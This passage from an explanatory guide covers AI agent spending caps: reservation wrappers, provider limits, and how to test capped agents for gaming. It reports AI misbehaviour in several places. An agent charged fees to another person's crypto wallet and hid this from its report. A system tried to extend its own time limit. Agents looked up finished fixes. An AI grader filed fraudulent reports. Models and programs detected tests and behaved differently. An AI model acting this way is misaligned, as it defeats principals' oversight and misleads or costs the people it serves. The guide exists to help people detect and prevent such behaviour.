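In the first row, all three sub-agents passed the check before any had recorded a cost. Reserving the estimated cost in one step prevented this, but allowed only one call at a time, because two reservations come to 62 units, which exceeds the limit. A second call would have fit after the first finished, because the first call's cost of 23 units plus a new reservation of 31 is 54. Dividing the limit in advance blocked all three calls, because each share was smaller than the estimate. With a total limit of 100 units, each share was large enough and all three calls went through.

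With a single agent, a four-line counter that used the same estimates worked as well as Khan's software. The software's advantage is in coordinating several agents. It uses the programming language Rust, whose compiler rejects code that would let two sub-agents spend the same money.

In a live test of reservation, an agent had a limit of 5 cents and a list of 40 tasks. It completed 22 tasks for 4.04 cents, and the other 18 were refused. The whole list would have cost about 7.3 cents, so even with perfect estimates the limit would have covered only about 27 tasks. Reserving more than the tasks cost therefore caused about 5 of the refusals, and the limit itself caused the other 13.

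The average reservation in that test was about 1.04 cents, 5.6 times the actual cost. The agent stopped with 0.96 cents left, which was too little for another reservation. An agent that makes one call at a time leaves at most about one reservation unspent, which hardly matters under a large limit. Parallel calls tie up more money because each needs its own reservation. They can also split the budget unevenly. When four sub-agents shared 5 cents on a first-come, first-served basis, one made 11 calls and another made 2.

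Better estimates reduce the waste. The provider's own token counter brought reservations to within about 10% of the actual cost, but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call. Cutting the safety margin is riskier, because in the worst case Khan observed, which involved complex tool descriptions, the unadjusted estimate had to be multiplied by 1.88 to cover the actual token count.

Khan excludes reasoning models from the guarantee, on the grounds that providers bill for hidden reasoning that the output limit doesn't cover. This is a serious exception, because most leading models now reason before they answer. A principal should check whether the provider's output limit includes reasoning tokens and, if it doesn't, set a separate limit on them.

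The provider's usage figures can also be incomplete, for example when the agent cancels a response partway through. The wrapper would then release too much of the reservation. It is safer to treat the whole reservation as spent until a final figure arrives.

### Alerts and provider limits

Overruns can be much larger when nothing blocks the spending. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, recounts a case from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google Cloud's security business. A global financial company was using an agent to resolve anomalies in its accounts. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record, making more than 15,000 API calls in under an hour. Churchill and Pogorelec (2026), in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*,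 both put the cost at $50,000.

No attacker caused this, and nothing suggests the agent was gambling. It spent about $3.30 per call and made more than four calls a second. A wrapper that checked a $1,000 limit before each call would have stopped it after about 300 calls, in little more than a minute.

A spending limit would not have prevented all the harm, because the agent could write directly to the company's billing databases and its loop disrupted live transactions. Churchill recommends that such an agent only propose corrections, for a person or a second check to apply. It should also stop and ask for help when a tool fails, instead of retrying endlessly.

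An alert based on the cloud bill would have come far too late. Wiggers reports in *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* that cloud billing runs about a day behind an agent's spending. At the accounting agent's rate, a day's delay would allow at least another $1.2 million of spending. Wiggers also describes an agent that set up $6,531 of oversized infrastructure in 24 hours.

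Providers offer their own limits, each of which covers only part of the problem. Khan considers these limits stronger than a wrapper within their scope because the agent's code cannot bypass them.

| Setting | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum output length | One call | The total cost of many calls |
| OpenAI's organisation-wide spending limit | One organisation's account | Budgets for individual agents, and spending with other providers |
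| Anthropic's workspace spending limit | One workspace | Budgets for agents that share the workspace, and spending with other providers |
| An Amazon cloud budget with an action that revokes access | One account | Budgets for individual agents, and any spending before the action takes effect |

A spending limit may block calls or only send a message, and the setting's name doesn't show which. A principal can find out by setting a limit of a dollar or two on a test account and letting an agent try to spend past it. The test should include parallel calls, as well as automatic refills if the live account uses them. If calls don't stop, the setting is only an alert. If they stop late, the likely overrun is the delay multiplied by the agent's fastest rate of spending.

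Khan recommends setting the provider's limit and, within it, a separate limit for each agent. The provider's limit still applies if the wrapper has a bug or the agent makes a call that doesn't go through the wrapper.

### Whether agents can estimate what they will need

An enforced limit stops the overspending, but the agent still has to finish its work before the money runs out. Lin and colleagues found that the models they tested usually underestimated how much more they would need. They first let each model complete a task without a budget limit and recorded its actions and spending. They then replayed the record up to each turn and asked the same model to give a range for the remaining cost or declare the task impossible. They asked afterwards to keep the cost of making the estimates separate from the cost of the task.

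The tasks were a box-pushing puzzle, questions that required several searches, software repairs and the simulated warehouse. Across them, the correlation between success and the quality of the estimates was only about 0.35. Lin and colleagues describe this figure in one place as being for the accuracy of the ranges and in another as being for predictions of success, so it is best treated as approximate.

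A more capable agent is not necessarily a better judge of its budget. On the search questions, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded 76% of the time, but its estimated ranges contained the true remaining cost only 23% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 71% of the time, and its ranges were right 37% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the most accurate ranges on any task, at 50% in the warehouse.

Poor estimates can still help stop hopeless runs. Ending a run when the agent declared the task impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens on runs that would have failed. It also ended some runs that would have succeeded, which lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Agents usually recognised failure only in the last fifth of a run, so the savings would be larger if they recognised it sooner.

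Training improved some of these judgements much more than others. Learning from examples raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, from 25.5% to about 90% when it predicted whether it could finish. Even after further training with reinforcement learning, the cost ranges it predicted contained the true cost at most 47% of the time. Reinforcement learning without the examples failed completely.

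A principal may not need the agent's own estimate. In the warehouse, Lin and colleagues compared the models with a projection that assumes the agent will keep spending at its average rate so far. The models usually predicted storage use better, but the projection often predicted cost just as well. A wrapper can calculate that projection without using extra tokens.

### Runs that end with nothing to show

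Agents can also fail to act on a budget they know about. *Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) gave agents millions of items to process, such as product listings, with far too few tokens to read each one. An agent had to build a tool, such as a short program or a small trained model, to process the whole list. Each agent had 10 hours and 5 million tokens, with output tokens counting double and reused input tokens counting a tenth. It could check its remaining budget at any time, and it was told that the run would end when the budget ran out.

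Ten models each attempted three tasks twice. Of the 60 runs, 21 ended when the tokens ran out, and 8 of those had not delivered the required file. GPT 5.6 Sol accounted for 4 of the 8. In one of its runs, a summary of its reasoning mentioned needing to monitor the budget, but it then started a script that labelled thousands of examples through paid calls, and the budget soon ran out. Checking the balance before starting a script is not enough if the script can spend everything before the next check. A principal could give each script its own smaller limit.

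Sonthalia and colleagues repeated the 21 runs with the same stated budget but without the forced stop. Some average scores improved greatly.

| Model and task | With the stop | After repeating the stopped runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, detecting AI-written text | 0.713 | 0.929 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, detecting AI-written text | 0.500 | 0.800 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, extracting product details | 0.184 | 0.386 |
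| GPT 5.6 Sol, judging search results | 0.198 | 0.272 |

On the detection task, an agent that delivers nothing scores 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. Opus 5 did better with the extra tokens than when it judged each text directly.

These gains probably overstate the harm done by the stop. The repeats started over instead of continuing the original runs, so luck could have changed the results in either direction. Many of the original runs had also gone badly, and a second attempt after a bad one tends to go better even under the same conditions. Across all 60 runs, the number that were clearly worse than the same model's direct answers fell only from 48 to 47.

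Having budget left didn't guarantee a good result either. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite opened one file and read only the first 49 lines, despite a warning that there were more. It answered 49 of the millions of items and declared the task complete with about 4.95 million tokens unspent.

An agent can reduce the damage from a forced stop by saving a usable result early and improving it later. The benchmark graded whatever was in the file when the run ended, so even a crude complete answer would have scored higher than an empty file. The wrapper can reserve a small part of the budget only for saving the agent's work.

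### Showing or hiding the remaining budget

The Agent in a Bottle experiment cannot show whether a visible budget helps, because every agent could see its budget. Evidence from other studies is limited but mostly favours showing the budget. A budget display seemed to help Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, although budget messages alone did little for the small models that Lamb and colleagues tested.

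An agent that cannot see its budget doesn't know when money is running short, so it can't save its work in time or switch to a cheaper method. An agent that remembers earlier runs ending at the same point can also infer the budget, so hiding it won't work for long.

The main argument for hiding an agent's budget from it is that an agent near its limit may see that further losses won't count against it, and gamble. This argument is weak for tokens and computing time, because spending them rarely earns the agent more of them. It is stronger for an agent that trades or bets and can lose more than its balance, but a principal who reserves the largest possible loss before each action can usually show that agent its budget too.

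A visible budget is most useful when it is accurate and hard to overlook. Agents in Sonthalia and colleagues' experiment had to request their balance, but a wrapper can add the balance to every result an agent receives. That balance should exclude money already reserved, because an agent with $10 unspent and $8 reserved can start only $2 of new work.

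## Testing a capped agent for gaming

An agent games a cap when it follows the rule but defeats the rule's purpose. For example, it can stay within its spending limit on every run and still cause the losses its principal wanted to prevent. The wrapper's records will show only that the agent stayed within its limit, so the principal has to test for gaming separately.

### Ways to game a cap

An agent can delay losses until after the measuring period ends. For example, a purchasing agent with a monthly budget can choose a supplier that charges little now and a large fee next month. Closing a losing account has a similar effect, because the next account starts with no recorded losses. Many hedge funds charge investors about 20% of profits, but only on gains above the fund's previous peak. CAIA, a professional body for investment specialists, describes a fund that falls from $100 to $80 and then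 closes. The investor moves the $80 to another fund, which brings it back to $100 and charges $4 for the gain. The original fund would have charged nothing for the same recovery.

An agent can also shift harm to something nobody measures. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects researchers' accounts of surprising AI behaviour. In one, a learned controller for an experimental fusion reactor kept the plasma stable by using magnetic coils meant for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The objective didn't include strain. The physicists asked the team not to use that strategy again, and a controller retrained without those coils also succeeded.

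If each sub-agent has its own cap, an agent can split its work among several so that gains add up while each loss stays capped. It can also do nothing, which never breaches a cap but leaves the task undone.

Some agents have tampered with the limit or found someone else to pay. *The AI Scientist* (2024) describes a Sakana AI system that sometimes tried to extend its own time limit instead of making its experiments faster. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI model with no funds for a task charged the fees to someone else's cryptocurrency wallet and left this out of its final report. In another 2026 case, reported by SiliconANGLE, OpenAI agents could work out when their sessions were about to end. A principal therefore can't assume that an agent is unaware of a forced stop just because nobody told it.

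### Splitting work among sub-agents

Suppose two sub-agents each take an independent, fair bet of plus or minus 10. The principal can give each sub-agent a cap of 1, or put a single cap of 2 on their total.

| Outcome | Chance | True total | Total with separate caps | Total with one cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both win | 25% | +20 | +20 | +20 |
| One wins, one loses | 50% | 0 | +9 | 0 |
| Both lose | 25% | −20 | −2 | −2 |
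| Mean | | 0 | 9 | 4.5 |

A shared cap and separate caps both limit the total charged loss to 2, but separate caps double the apparent profit because one sub-agent's loss no longer cancels the other's gain. The difference grows with the number of sub-agents. With ten sub-agents capped at 0.2 each, the joint capped mean is 49, compared with about 11.6 under one cap of 2.

With separate caps, the sub-agents can score a profit without risk by taking opposite sides of the same coin toss. One wins 10 and the other loses 10, but the cap counts the loss as only 1, so their joint score is always 9 while the true total is always zero. A test that checked only for large swings in the total would miss this.

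The remedy is to cap the sub-agents' combined loss, although this still leaves some incentive to gamble. If both sub-agents take the same side of the same toss, they win or lose 20 together, and with their combined loss capped at 2, the mean is again 9. The principal therefore also needs to limit related bets.

Hedge fund investors face the same problem when they hold several funds. If each fund charges a 20% incentive fee, an investor who gains $10 in one fund and loses $10 in another pays $2 on a total profit of zero. In *The Performance of Hedge Fund Performance Fees*, Ben-David, Birru and Rossi find that over 22 years, incentive fees took about 50% of the funds' combined profits, although the average contract specified about 20%. They attribute the gap to the one-sided fees, investors who chased past returns, and funds that closed after losses.

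*Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that can modify its own code. The system has a cap on each run and a session budget that stops new agents from starting. If agents already running can still spend up to their caps, the principal should count their unspent allowances towards the total.

### Imitating a skilled manager

Even if the total cap works, a long record of gains is weak evidence that an agent is skilled. *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010) shows that unskilled fund managers can earn much of the pay meant for skilled ones. Most fee contracts resemble a reward with a floor at zero, because the manager shares the gains but not the losses.

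An earlier version of the article, *The Hedge Fund Game* (2007), gives the example of an invented manager called Oz, who has no investment skill:

1. Oz raises $100 million and sells 111 contracts, each of which pays $1 million if an event with a 10% chance happens that year. At the fair price of $100,000 each, they bring in about $11 million.
2. Oz puts all the money into government bonds that pay 4%, so the fund can cover every contract.
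3. Nine times in ten, the event doesn't happen and the fund gains 15.5%. Otherwise the fund pays out $111 million and has about $4.5 million left.

Oz has a 59% chance of completing five years without a crash and expects to earn more than $19 million in fees over that time. His strategy is a form of selling insurance against rare events. Requiring the fund to hold enough money in advance to cover its largest possible loss wouldn't stop him, because the fund already does this with its investors' money.

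The method works for any target. To outperform a benchmark by a factor of *x* in one period, the manager sells enough fair bets to multiply the fund by *x* with probability 1/*x* and lose everything otherwise. The chance of imitating a whole record is therefore

1 / (*x*₁ × *x*₂ × … × *x*ₜ)

This is also the highest chance that Ville's inequality allows. Foster and Young calculate the chance that an imitator avoids exposure.

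| Annual return above the benchmark | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 91% | 82% |
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 5% | 78% | 61% | 38% |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 20% | 40% | 16% | 3% |

Requiring daily instead of annual reports doesn't change these figures, because each daily target is smaller and easier to imitate. *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* also describes risking very rare, large losses as a good way to disguise luck as skill.

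Delaying the manager's pay doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the manager of a $100 million fund receives 20% of the excess return after ten years, and the benchmark doubles in that time. An unskilled manager who imitates an excess return of 3% a year has a 74% chance of collecting $13.8 million. Making managers invest their own money in the fund also does little to deter imitation, because the bets cost them nothing on average.

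Penalties fail because any penalty that keeps out unskilled managers who don't mind risk also keeps out skilled ones. Suppose both managers must deposit $10 million, which they forfeit if the fund crashes. A skilled manager who can reliably beat the benchmark by 3% a year could have earned an extra $3.4 million by investing that deposit, so the job is worth taking only if the fees exceed $3.4 million. An unskilled manager has a 74% chance of earning the fees and a 26% chance of losing the deposit, so the fees must also exceed $3.4 million for him to come out ahead on average.

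This argument is weaker for AI agents, because most of them can't turn down the job and invest the deposit elsewhere. A principal could therefore set a penalty high enough to make imitation unprofitable without driving away skilled agents, as long as the agent's objective counts the penalty in full.

Besides returns, the principal can examine the agent's orders. *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* concludes that postponing bonuses or reclaiming them after losses won't stop gaming unless managers' positions and strategies are also visible. A principal who can read every order an AI agent places can see more than most hedge fund investors can. In the example, the orders would show on the first day that Oz's profits came from selling insurance.

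### Selecting among many capped agents

Selection can produce the same illusion even if none of the agents tries to imitate skill. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 unskilled agents, each of which makes fair bets until it has either ten times its starting money or nothing. Each has a one-in-ten chance of success, so about 100 will look skilled. If the developer reports only those, readers won't know that the other 900 or so lost everything.

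Even if 10 of the 1,000 agents always reached the target through skill, about 99 of the other 990 would reach it by luck, so fewer than one in ten of the successful agents would be skilled.

The remedy is to retest the successful agents with new bets and the original starting sum. About 10 of the 100 lucky agents would pass a second test, and about one would pass a third. With only one round of testing, the target must rise with the number of agents. For 1,000 unskilled agents, the target would have to be 20,000 times the starting sum to leave less than a 5% chance that any of them passes.

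The problem is worse if the agents can lose more than they own, as in the coin game, because more of them then reach the target by luck. The developer's results should therefore include every debt and every agent that started, even agents that went broke or whose runs someone deleted.

### A task that separates boldness from timidity

A useful test task gives the bold agent, the timid agent and the one with good judgement different best choices. The coin game can't reveal timidity, because its silver coin has both the higher mean and no risk. A better task would offer three options each round:

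- The safe option gains $1.
- The sound bet wins $6 or loses $2 with equal chance, for a mean gain of $2.
- The long shot wins $20 or loses $30 with equal chance, for a mean loss of $5.

The survival model of Jarne Ornia and colleagues gives these best first choices for an agent that maximises its expected money.

| Starting budget | Rounds | With the cap | Without the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 1 | Long shot | Sound bet |
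| $2 | 20 | Safe option | Sound bet |
| $1,000 | 1 | Sound bet | Sound bet |
| $1,000 | 20 | Sound bet | Sound bet |

With $2 and one round left, the long shot is worth (20 − 2)/2 = $9 to the capped agent, compared with $2 for the sound bet. With 20 rounds left, either bet has a 50% chance of ruining the agent, which would then lose the income from the other 19 rounds. With $1,000, the agent could survive 20 long shots in a row, so the cap has no effect.

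If an agent takes long shots only in the first row, it is probably exploiting its limited liability. If it also takes them with $1,000, it has some other reason to gamble or has misunderstood the odds. Choosing the safe option with $2 and 20 rounds left is a reasonable response to the cap, but choosing it with $1,000 suggests the agent is overly cautious for some other reason.

The instructions must state who pays any debt, which the coin game's prompt left unclear. The principal also needs enough runs to tell a real difference from chance, which can produce a gap of about 20 percentage points between two rows of 50 runs each.

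### Four measures for the real task

The principal can then apply four measures to the agent's actual work. Each can reveal gambling, timidity or evasion.

| Measure | Sign of gambling | Sign of timidity | Sign of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several budgets and horizons | More risk when the budget is small and the end is near | Less useful work when the budget is small, even with plenty of time | Recorded spending falls with the budget, but the amount of work doesn't |
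| A matched run without the cap | Less risk without the cap | More useful work without the cap | Fewer unrecorded costs without the cap |
| Spread of outcomes near the limit | Wider spread | Narrower spread and a lower average | Many totals just below the limit |
| Total cost | Large losses beyond the cap | Low cost and little finished work | Lower recorded cost but no lower total cost |

The principal should test the agent on the same task at several budgets and horizons, because harder tasks can also make it look bold or timid. If the agent does as much work with less money, it may have found a cheaper method, so the principal has to check how it saved the money. If it does less work, the money may just have run out. The agent's own requests for more money don't settle whether it needed more. Ramp Labs gave a GPT-5.4 coding agent a fixed budget of 50,000 tokens and found that capable coding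 models were poor judges of when their work justified extra spending.

Comparing the capped agent with a matched run without the cap requires two versions of that run, preferably in a simulation, to separate the effect of limited liability from that of the threat of ruin. In the first version, the run still stops at the limit, but the agent's score counts the final loss in full. If the agent then takes fewer long shots, limited liability was encouraging it to gamble. In the second, the agent can go into debt and carry on. If it becomes bolder only in this version, the threat of ruin was making it timid.

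An agent trained under a cap may keep its habits when the cap is removed, so finding no difference between its capped and uncapped runs doesn't prove that the cap had no effect. In that case, the principal needs to compare it with a second agent trained without the cap. An agent can also finish more work without the cap because it has a larger budget. The principal can avoid this problem by comparing only the choices made before the capped run reaches its limit.

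Comparing matched runs can reveal gaming but understate how often it happens. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, tested coding agents with and without access to places where they could find finished fixes. Removing that access cut the success rate of Opus 4.8 Max from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 from 74.7% to 54.0%. But an audit of the original runs found that Opus had looked up the fix in 63% of its successes, or about 55% of all tasks. Its success rate fell by only 14 points, so it could apparently have solved many of those tasks without looking up the fix. The restrictions may also have removed some legitimate help, in which case the drop overstates how much the agents relied on the loophole.

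To test whether a cap changes how widely an agent's outcomes vary near the limit, the principal should start some runs, chosen at random, with little money left. Otherwise the agents near the limit will mostly be those that had already taken risks or drawn difficult tasks, and their results will vary widely even if the cap has no effect on them.

A narrow spread of results can also mislead, because an agent like Oz has steady results until the crash. If a disaster has a 1% chance per run, there is still about a 5% chance of seeing none in 300 runs. The principal therefore needs to calculate what the agent's commitments could cost, as well as record what they have cost so far. Many totals just below the limit may show only that the agent used its budget well. They are more suspicious if the same bills also appear in another account.

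A test of a capped agent should measure total cost, including spending by sub-agents, charges to other people's accounts, damage to equipment, time spent on repairs and bills that arrive after the run. Suppose halving an agent's budget from $100 to $50 cuts its recorded spending from $95 to $48 but raises its other costs from $5 to $60. The lower cap appears to save $47, but the total cost rises from $100 to $108.

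To check whether the agent is delaying costs, the principal can vary when the measuring period ends and keep recording afterwards. If large bills always arrive just after the period ends, whatever the date, the agent is probably timing them. Large bills just after a single month-end cutoff would be weak evidence, because many ordinary bills arrive then.

Overspending alone doesn't prove evasion either. The wrapper may have counted the spending late, and Lin and colleagues found that agents often underestimate what they need. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assesses how far an agent *knowingly* went beyond its intended scope, which includes using resources it was not meant to have. It separately assesses what the agent did to avoid detection. An accidental overrun would score low on both measures, and secretly using someone else's money would score high.

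### Checking the test itself

The principal should take costs from payment records and system logs, since an agent may leave some costs out of its report. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. In none of them did the agent effectively disable monitoring or erase the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. This is only moderately reassuring, because the list can't include incidents that nobody noticed.

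Logs also help only if someone reads them. OpenAI found the cryptocurrency case three months later, in an audit of earlier runs. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the 19 incidents OpenAI had disclosed by mid-October came to light months after they happened. In one of them, an AI grader didn't consistently flag the misbehaviour, and in another, an AI grader tried to submit fraudulent reports of its own findings. A principal who uses an AI grader should therefore have people check a random sample of its judgements, including runs it passed.

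An agent may also behave differently if it detects the test. Dharna and colleagues recount that Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, suspected it was being tested because one sentence about pizza toppings didn't fit the documents around it. They also describe an older experiment with self-copying computer programs, in which researchers tested each new variant in isolation and discarded any that copied itself faster than its parent. The programs evolved to detect the test environment and stop copying themselves there, but they copied quickly elsewhere. A tester could easily have mistaken the lack of copying for timidity.

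The principal can reduce this risk by building tests from real tasks and comparing the results with logs from ordinary work. If the agent is cautious in tests but takes more risks in similar situations at work, the principal should set the cap according to its behaviour at work.
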